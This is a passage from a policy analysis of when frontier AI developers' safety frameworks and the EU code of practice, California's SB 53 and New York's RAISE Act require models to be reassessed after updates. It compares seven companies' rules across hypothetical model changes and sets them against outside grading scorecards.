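The same difficulties arise on a smaller scale when a company tests a version saved shortly before the end of training. Some developers want to test such a version and then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes stayed within bounds, but the Forum says these methods aren't yet reliable. TecStudio reports an example of late changes at OpenAI. An employee, Tibo, attributed some of the gap between early praise for GPT-6.2 Astra and later complaints to changes made in the days before launch. He said these came after some users had tried the model, with no new tests in between. He was explaining complaints about everyday use, and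 his remark doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any safety tests.

The Forum also suggests that a company could treat its results as valid only for a limited time, because outsiders often find better ways to use a model soon after its release. How long would depend on how quickly techniques are improving in each field. Microsoft's old schedule of repeating its deeper assessments every six months had this effect.

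## Whether EU, California and New York rules supply the missing triggers

The law may still require an assessment when a company's own framework lets it update a model without new tests. The European Union, California and New York all regulate the most advanced models. The EU's code of practice has fairly precise rules on when to reassess an updated model. The two state laws mostly require a company to publish its own rules and follow them.

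### Who the EU rules bind

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, then assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. It doesn't list events that call for a new assessment or set an interval between assessments. Those details are in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

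Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

The Act still binds Meta. A company that hasn't signed the code may show by other appropriate means that it complies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta therefore has to evaluate its models and manage their systemic risks, but can propose its own timing. If its rules were looser than the code's, it would presumably have to persuade the Commission that they were good enough.

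These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, but enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models was due to begin on schedule (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*).

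### Lighter tests and full assessments

Under Measure 1.2 of the safety chapter, signatories run "lighter-touch model evaluations", which can be automated, at "appropriate trigger points" throughout a model's life. The code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the compute the model uses when it runs, or its affordances (what it can reach and use, such as tools).

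Each company chooses its own trigger points, but Measure 1.1 requires it to describe and justify them in its framework. A company could, for example, test every four months and after each post-training run, but it must have some trigger points. If these tests, monitoring after release or a serious incident give cause for concern, the company has to investigate more widely or deeply, or carry out a full assessment.

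In a full assessment, the company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must do all this before the model goes on the market, and again in two cases set out in Measure 7.6: when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks, and when a six-monthly deadline falls due for its most capable models.

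Measure 7.6 mainly covers updates to the Model Report, which the company gives to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The updated report must be based on a full assessment, so the company can't simply republish last year's scores, though Anthropic's current policy seems to allow that. The company may still reuse any part of an earlier assessment that remains appropriate, and after a small change that could be most of it.

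### When a change undermines the justification

The code gives several examples of grounds for a new assessment:

- A condition has arisen that the company had said would invalidate its justification.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through post-training, new tools or more computation at the time of use.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
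- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, or have materially improved the methods for testing models.

This list covers most of the gaps in the company frameworks. One of the code's examples is new tools, though Amazon's update clause leaves it unclear whether they would trigger a new assessment. A powerful new jailbreak would also count if the company had relied on the model's refusals. A fall in the price of computation would count too if it let attackers run a model for much longer than its testers had.

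When a company deliberately makes a change that triggers an update to its report, the code also requires it to finish the full assessment before offering the changed model on the market. Suppose a company releases a model in May and plans to let it run code from October. If running code would materially undermine the justification the company gave in May, it must complete the new assessment before customers get the tool. The Seoul commitments left this case open. For changes outside the company's control, such as an incident, the code allows "a reasonable amount of time". In some cases the company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, but this extension doesn't apply to the assessment.

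"Materially" has no numerical threshold, and the company still makes the first judgment. But "reasonable grounds" is an objective test, so the AI Office could find that the grounds existed even if the company hadn't recognized them. Google DeepMind's rule for later versions is harder to challenge because it depends on what the company itself believes.

A large but harmless gain is a less clear case. A model that has become much better at translation has materially different capabilities, so the second example, read literally, covers it. But under the code, signatories are to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, so a gain in translation probably wouldn't require a full assessment.

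### The six-monthly deadline

A company must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on any model that is among its most capable on the market. It is exempt if any one of these is true:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model for every risk the company has identified.

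The exemption for unchanged models doesn't contain the word "materially", so the deadline also covers small gains that add up. Suppose a company assesses its flagship model in January, then makes five small improvements, none large enough to undermine the January justification. By July, the company owes an updated report based on a full assessment, unless another exemption applies. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is slightly looser, because it treats an update as unnecessary if capabilities haven't *materially* changed.

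The deadline stops applying once a model is no longer among the company's most capable. A cheaper, older model could therefore stay in wide use for years without another scheduled assessment, although the rule about an undermined justification would still apply. Like OpenAI's framework, the code has no rule for when a company claims the exemption because of a planned release and then delays that release.

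### Models similar to one already assessed

The reference model can be one that has passed a full assessment and whose report has gone to the AI Office, or any model that went on the market before the Commission published the safety chapter. In either case, the company must know enough about the model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to occur. It must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, though the company may disregard a minor gain that doesn't materially increase the risk. The company must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could foreseeably make the new model materially riskier.

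Suppose the reference model scores 60 on general reasoning and 45 on virology. A new model that scores 58 and 44 passes the benchmark test. One that scores 55 on reasoning and 57 on virology almost certainly fails it for biological risk, despite its lower reasoning score. Microsoft's screening measures only general abilities and could miss the second model.

If a model qualifies, the company doesn't have to use independent outside evaluators or publish a summary of its report, but it still has to identify the risks and run the benchmarks. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called the clause "pretty broad ranging". Its scope in practice depends on how companies interpret "minor".

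The rules on reference models limit gradual drift. If model B qualifies because it resembles model A, B probably can't serve as the reference for model C, because B hasn't completed a full assessment. The company has to compare C with A, so the comparison includes any gains since A. If A later stops qualifying as a reference, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. The rules are weaker where they accept older models, because a company may never have assessed those models to the code's standard.

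### One third of the original compute

The EU has a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The company's duties then cover only the modification.

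This threshold is high. If the original model used 6 × 10^25 operations, another company could use up to 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it without becoming a provider. That is twice the amount at which the EU presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission writes that companies modifying a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". A small fine-tuning run that removes a model's refusals would fall far below the threshold.

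The rule also doesn't apply to a developer's updates to its own model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, says that anything the original provider builds on the same large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle and "never a new model". A developer could therefore spend more on reinforcement learning than on pre-training, and the law would still treat the result as the same model. Measure 7.6, or a non-signatory's equivalent, would determine whether the developer had to reassess it.

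Microsoft's framework uses the same fraction but also applies it to Microsoft's own models, which makes its rule stricter than the guidelines on this point.

### California: the company defines a substantial modification

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

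Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. In that report, a large developer must also summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its own framework.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company determines when a model has changed enough to require a new report. One company could count only extra training as a substantial modification, while another also counted new tools, and both could comply. California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to several of the law's definitions each year, but it doesn't have to review this phrase.

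The law also does not require a new assessment for each substantial modification. If a company's framework makes tests of updated models optional and the company skips them, it would still have to produce a transparency report, but the report would have no new assessment to summarize. The law leaves the depth and timing of assessments to the company. It does give some support to the argument that the duty to summarize assessments assumes the company has made some, because the framework must also cover how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy a model.

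SB 53 does require companies to follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Amazon's promise to re-evaluate before major updates would become enforceable for any model the law covers. But where xAI writes that it "may" run tests, running none would not violate its framework.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. This is a calendar trigger for reporting. A company that assessed nothing during the quarter arguably has nothing to send, although its framework must explain how it assesses and manages risks from internal use.

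### New York: nearly the same rule, with a stronger regulator

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its final amendment on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will apply to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, with an exception for academic research at accredited universities in the state.

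The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amends the RAISE Act, uses California's compute and revenue thresholds. It requires a report for a new or "substantially modified" model, but it doesn't define "substantially modified" and leaves the criteria to the company's framework. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

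But New York gives its regulator more say over timing than California does. A large developer must send summaries of its internal-use assessments every three months unless a new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees to another schedule. In California, the company only has to specify another reasonable schedule. New York also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, including substantial modifications, so a framework that only repeated the words "substantial modifications" would be easier to challenge.

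The New York office can also make rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements. It could perhaps use these powers to make companies explain their criteria more fully. Its power to require a new assessment after a particular kind of update is less clear, because the Act mentions reporting and publication but not testing. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

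### What xAI and Microsoft took from the rules

The June 2026 list of events after which xAI may retest a model closely resembles the code's, but the code attaches duties to them.

| Event on xAI's list | Nearest wording in Measure 7.6 | xAI's framework | EU code, if the event undermines the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of an updated model | Material change in capabilities, tendencies or affordances | May run smaller tests | Full assessment before release |
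| Serious incident | Serious incident or near miss, including with a similar model | Will investigate; may run smaller tests | Full assessment within a reasonable time |
| Use or integration that materially increases risk | Material change in use or integration | May run smaller tests | Full assessment, before release if the change is deliberate |
| Basis for accepting the risks "has materially changed" | Justification "materially undermined" | May run smaller tests | Full assessment, before release if the change is deliberate |

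xAI seems to have combined the lighter tests of Measure 1.2 with the events of Measure 7.6. Under the code, lighter tests happen at chosen points whether or not anything has gone wrong, and an undermined justification calls for a full assessment. xAI offers only the lighter test in response to the more serious event, and makes even that optional. Its yearly full assessment is also less frequent than the code's six-monthly deadline.

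This doesn't put xAI in breach, because the code allows companies to publish a summarized version of their framework, and xAI may have given the AI Office firmer rules than the public has seen. But for models xAI offers in the EU, its signature on the safety chapter is a stronger commitment than its published framework.

Microsoft's scope test follows statutes such as the EU, California and New York laws. The EU threshold matters most because it is a tenth of the one in the state laws.

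That threshold could change. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to consider updating it. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, this part of Microsoft's framework could stop applying to a Microsoft model at 5 × 10^25, even though the framework's text would be the same.

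The code may also require six-monthly assessments like those Microsoft dropped from its framework in 2026. As a signatory, Microsoft must still give the AI Office an update on its most capable models every six months, unless an exemption applies.

### A common minimum, or each company's own rule

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations worldwide. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary, argued that the code turns the Act's broad duties into "concrete standards". This is largely true for updates, because signatories can no longer treat the pre-launch assessment as final and must finish a new one before releasing a change that undermines it.

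The opposing view fits the state laws better. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' safety plans and only required them to explain their approach. The final law requires companies to follow what they publish, but this can reward vague promises because they are harder to violate. New York's office may be able to push companies towards clearer criteria once the Act takes effect.

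Even under the EU code, companies choose the trigger points for lighter tests and make the first decision about what is material. They could be much more specific about both. METR's template for companies following the code, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), defines trigger points for both lighter and full evaluations, during development and after deployment. The AI Office can press a signatory to justify weaker trigger points, but if the company publishes only a summary of its framework, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the office has done so.

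## The same six model changes under seven frameworks

The EU code and both state laws leave the first decision about most updates to companies, so whether a changed model needs a new assessment still depends largely on the company's own framework. Applying all seven frameworks to the same changes shows how much their requirements differ.

### The model and the changes

Suppose a company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, assessed it in full, published the results and put it on sale through an API. The assessment covered biological weapons, a risk that all seven frameworks address. It placed the model below the level at which the company requires stronger safeguards, but not far below. The company then does one of six things:

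- It distils the model into a smaller one, which takes 5 × 10^24 operations to train and scores lower on every test.
- It releases one post-training update that uses 40 per cent of the original compute (8 × 10^25 operations) and clearly raises the model's biology scores.
- It releases three updates that use 20 per cent each (4 × 10^25 operations). Each raises the biology scores a little, and together they raise them at least as much as the single large update.
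- It connects the model to a code runner and to software for biological analysis, without changing the weights. The original tests included neither tool.
- It lets customers fine-tune the model, which the original assessment assumed they couldn't do.
- It changes nothing for twelve months.

In every case except the first and last, the company's engineers can't rule out in advance that the model will reach the level that calls for stronger safeguards, either as changed or as customers could now change it. In the case with three small updates, they can rule this out until the third.

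In the table, "evaluate" covers anything from a screening assessment to a full one. "Permitted" means the framework mentions the step but lets the company decide whether to take it. The first five columns count only duties that the change itself triggers, and scheduled duties appear under "Twelve months". The table leaves out legal duties and duties that apply only to use by the company's own staff. The OpenAI entries come from the Preparedness Framework.

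| Framework and duty | Distilled model | One 40% update | Three 20% updates | New tools | Fine-tuning opened | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: evaluate | Text does not say | Required | Text does not say | Text does not say | Not required | Not required |
| Amazon: publish | Text does not say | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Microsoft: evaluate | Not required | Required | Text does not say | Required | Required | Required |
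| Microsoft: publish | Not required | Text does not say | Text does not say | Text does not say | Text does not say | Not required |
| Meta: evaluate | Not required | Required | Text does not say | Required | Text does not say | Permitted |
| Meta: publish | Not required | Required | Text does not say | Required | Required | Permitted |
| xAI: evaluate | Text does not say | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Required |
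| xAI: publish | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Anthropic: evaluate | Not required | Text does not say | Text does not say | Text does not say | Not required | Not required |
| Anthropic: publish | Not required | Text does not say | Text does not say | Text does not say | Not required | Required |
| OpenAI: evaluate | Not required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
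| OpenAI: publish | Not required | Text does not say | Text does not say | Text does not say | Text does not say | Not required |
| Google DeepMind: evaluate | Text does not say | Required | Required | Text does not say | Not required | Not required |
| Google DeepMind: publish | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### One large update or three small ones

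Five of the seven frameworks clearly require an evaluation after the single large update. Only two, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, clearly require one after the three small updates, although together those updates use more compute and improve the model at least as much.

Microsoft screens a model again after fine-tuning that uses more than one third of the base model's compute, which here is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. The large update exceeds that threshold, but none of the three small ones does. The small updates total 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and Microsoft doesn't say whether to add them together. Amazon likewise doesn't say whether several small updates can together count as "major". Meta would add them up, but it might not consider the resulting 60 per cent increase in compute "substantial".

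Splitting the gain into small updates doesn't affect OpenAI's rule, because the rule compares the model with a danger threshold, not with an earlier version. By the last update, there is a plausible chance that the model has reached the threshold. Google DeepMind compares the model with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment, so the small gains add up.

Anthropic's entry is uncertain even for the large update. The company must publish an analysis when it deploys a "significantly more capable" model, but it sets no numerical threshold, so a clear gain in biology might or might not qualify. The xAI entries are also open to dispute. If xAI's promise to evaluate models before public release covers every new version, the entries for both kinds of update should be "required".

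These results depend partly on the engineers' doubts. If the engineers were confident that the gains were harmless, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would no longer have to evaluate any of these changes. Microsoft would still have to screen the large update, because its one-third rule doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the risk. The rule is crude, but it would be useful if the engineers were wrong.

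### Distillation, tools and access to fine-tuning

No framework clearly requires an evaluation of the distilled model. Microsoft's scope test excludes it if only the smaller model's own training counts under the law. OpenAI presumes that distilled versions of a model below its High threshold need no extra safety measures. For Amazon, Google DeepMind and xAI, the requirement depends on whether the company treats the model as a new frontier model. Under Google DeepMind's glossary, that depends on which training run gave the model its base capabilities, which is unclear for a distilled model because it has its own run but learns from another model's outputs. Skipping the evaluation is usually low-risk because the distilled model is weaker than the original, unless it has also lost some of the original's refusals.

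The frameworks differ more on tools. Meta evaluates a model together with the scaffolding and tools "available for the proposed deployment scenario". Its original assessment would therefore not cover a code runner added later, and either tool could require a new report. OpenAI and Microsoft would also have to evaluate the change, because it undermines the basis of the earlier assessment. Amazon's clause mentions only "underlying capabilities". Google DeepMind's rule covers later versions of a model, but it isn't clear whether the same weights with new tools count as one. Anthropic's wording is similarly unclear, because it refers to deploying a more capable model.

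Microsoft and OpenAI both name access to fine-tuning as a possible reason for a new assessment. Google DeepMind's rule doesn't apply because the model is no more capable on the day customers get access. Amazon says it trains models to resist malicious fine-tuning by customers, but it doesn't promise to test that resistance again when it opens fine-tuning on a model already in use. This omission is serious because the original assessment never had to rely on that resistance.

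Meta says it would update its report if it deployed a model "with more affordances", and fine-tuning access fits that description. It doesn't say whether the update needs new test results. Meta could revise the report by reasoning alone, which would be inadequate unless its testers had already fine-tuned the model.

### A year without changes

Microsoft must screen the unchanged model at least every six months, and xAI must carry out a full assessment within the year. xAI's assessment is deeper, but Microsoft would find a problem sooner. Neither framework requires the company to publish the results.

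Anthropic, by contrast, must publish at least two Risk Reports in the same period, but the reports could rely on year-old tests. Meta may re-evaluate its safeguards "periodically", while Amazon, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no rule that would lead to a new evaluation.

### Why the baseline matters

Anthropic's former rule required a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute. Whether an update reached that threshold depended on which earlier model it was compared with. Suppose a company releases three updates, each of which multiplies effective compute by 1.9. None reaches the threshold when compared with the previous release. Compared with the last assessed model, however, effective compute has risen 1.9-fold after the first update, 3.6-fold after the second (1.9 × 1.9) and 6.9-fold after the third (1.9 × 1.9 × 1.9), so the third would require an assessment.

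If the company kept comparing each version only with the one before it, ten such updates would multiply effective compute by about 600 without triggering the rule. All ten would stay under the limit even if it were two instead of four, so a better baseline would help more than a lower limit.

Google DeepMind defines its baseline most clearly, as the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. Meta defines one only for compute, Microsoft doesn't define its "base model", and Amazon and xAI name no baseline. xAI's yearly assessment and Microsoft's six-monthly screening limit how long small gains can build up, but Amazon has no such limit. OpenAI measures models against danger thresholds instead of an earlier model.

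Under Anthropic's current rule, publishing even a brief analysis of each update's risks would reset the baseline, so each update would be only 1.9 times the baseline. If Anthropic published no analysis in between, the third update would be 6.9 times the baseline.

### Who decides that a change is material

Every framework leaves this decision to the company, and only some specify who within the company makes it. OpenAI gives unclear cases to its Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group. The Future of Life Institute recommended in July 2026 that they lose this power. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate.

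At Microsoft, experts independent of the development team decide whether to involve outside evaluators. They would be a sensible choice to decide what counts as a material change too, but the framework doesn't assign that decision. Amazon must report threshold results to senior leaders, but this duty doesn't cover a decision not to test, because that decision produces no result.

Meta is developing a protocol that will let employees report breaches of its framework confidentially or anonymously. Reports will go to an internal governance team and to the two executives responsible for the assessments, the Director of Alignment and Risk and the Chief AI Officer. A report of a missed assessment would be a complaint about these executives' own work, so the governance team is an important check, provided that it can act without their approval.

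### Could an outsider detect a missed assessment?

The table contains 14 cases in which a company clearly has to evaluate a model. The framework also clearly requires the company to publish something about the same change in only two of them, both Meta's. In the other 12, a company could skip the evaluation without leaving a gap in its required publications.

Some of these 12 cases are less clear than others. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", which might include the large update. Microsoft says its documentation will include a summary of the deeper assessment, but later says only that it "may" adjust customer documentation.

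When a company launches a model without a report, as happened with Grok 4 and GPT-4.1, it may still have run the tests. Small updates attract less attention, and users may not know about them. Researchers could show that a model had improved by running the same public benchmark before and after an update, but they couldn't tell how much compute the company had used or what it had tested privately.

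Thresholds are also hard to check from outside. For its previous index, the Future of Life Institute examined version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and found no clear mapping from the framework's danger thresholds to specific tests or scores. An outsider who measured a large gain in a model's biology capabilities therefore couldn't show that the model now had a plausible chance of reaching the High threshold, which would oblige OpenAI to act.

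Employees are much better placed to notice a missed assessment. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored how well each framework supports people who speak up. Anthropic got 90 per cent, Microsoft and xAI 75, OpenAI 25, and Amazon, Google DeepMind and Meta zero, though Meta introduced its new reporting protocol after the scoring. The scores cover only the frameworks, so a company may protect whistleblowers under a separate policy that wasn't counted.

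An outside audit could also find a missed assessment, but vague triggers make this harder. Anthropic's yearly reviewer would find it much easier to confirm that the company published a Risk Report on time than to confirm that an update was not "significantly more capable".

### How outside graders score the frameworks

Graders have mostly checked whether a framework contains the elements of good risk management. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria with 21 indicators, with each criterion graded from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). The paper offers the rubric for others to use and does not grade any company's framework.

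SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100 per cent. Researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the results for consistency. A statement that a company "may" do something earned less than a firm commitment. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54 per cent, so companies could improve greatly by copying one another.

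One criterion, evaluation frequency, is closely related to the six changes. For full marks, a company had to repeat its evaluations both at set times and after set increases in effective compute, and justify the frequency it chose. The table below compares the results with METR's credit for evaluation timing, the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades for safety frameworks, and how many of the six changes clearly require an evaluation under each framework.

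| Company | Evaluations clearly required, out of six | METR credit for timing | SaferAI: evaluation frequency | SaferAI: overall | Future of Life Institute: framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1 | Yes | 0% | 18% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | 4 | Yes | 75% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 2 | Yes | 0% | 21% | C- |
| xAI | 1 | No | 0% | 16% | D |
| Anthropic | 0 | Yes | 100% | 34% | B- |
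| OpenAI | 4 | Yes | 0% | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | Yes | 10% | 20% | C |

The columns differ partly because METR and SaferAI measured different things. METR gave credit for any concrete timing, including a test before launch. SaferAI looked for a regular schedule, so it gave OpenAI no credit for a rule that would require an evaluation after four of the six changes. That score is a harsh judgment of OpenAI's timing overall, though it fairly reflects whether OpenAI would retest an unchanged model.

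The three best scores for evaluation frequency were for rules that the companies have since removed or weakened. Anthropic scored 100 per cent for Version 2.2's fourfold and six-month rules, which it has since dropped. Naver scored 90 per cent for a quarterly review that no longer exists. Microsoft scored 75 per cent for its 2025 framework, before it stopped repeating the deeper assessment every six months.

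Such a change would barely affect the overall score. Evaluation frequency makes up a quarter of the score for monitoring capabilities. That score is 40 per cent of a broader monitoring category, which is half of one of four equally weighted dimensions. Evaluation frequency therefore accounts for 1.25 per cent of the total (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25). If Anthropic had lost every point for it and nothing else had changed, its overall score would have fallen from 34 to about 33 per cent, level with OpenAI's.

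SaferAI acknowledges that it scored whether commitments were present, not whether they were well designed or whether companies kept them. It also discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 per cent. Rankings also depend on the evidence used. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts companies' wider safety work, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20.

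The Future of Life Institute's index is broader still, with 37 indicators in six areas, of which safety frameworks are one. Experts graded the areas that matched their expertise, without fixed weights, and the institute averaged their grades. The four indicators for frameworks cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. None is specifically about when to reassess a model, although the one for treating risks includes continuous monitoring. The institute took these indicators from SaferAI and drew on its evidence, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

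A company's framework grade can also reflect more than the document. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published frameworks, but each received a D-, one step below xAI's D. The institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. This may be a fair view of the companies' overall safety, but it makes the grade a poor guide to what a published framework would require after an update.

Researchers have paid less attention to reassessment than to other parts of risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews unresolved problems in risk planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. To keep its scope manageable, it leaves out "Monitoring and Review", the part of standard risk management that would cover repeated assessments. It also warns that a short list of known problems in an area may only mean that few people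 have studied that area.
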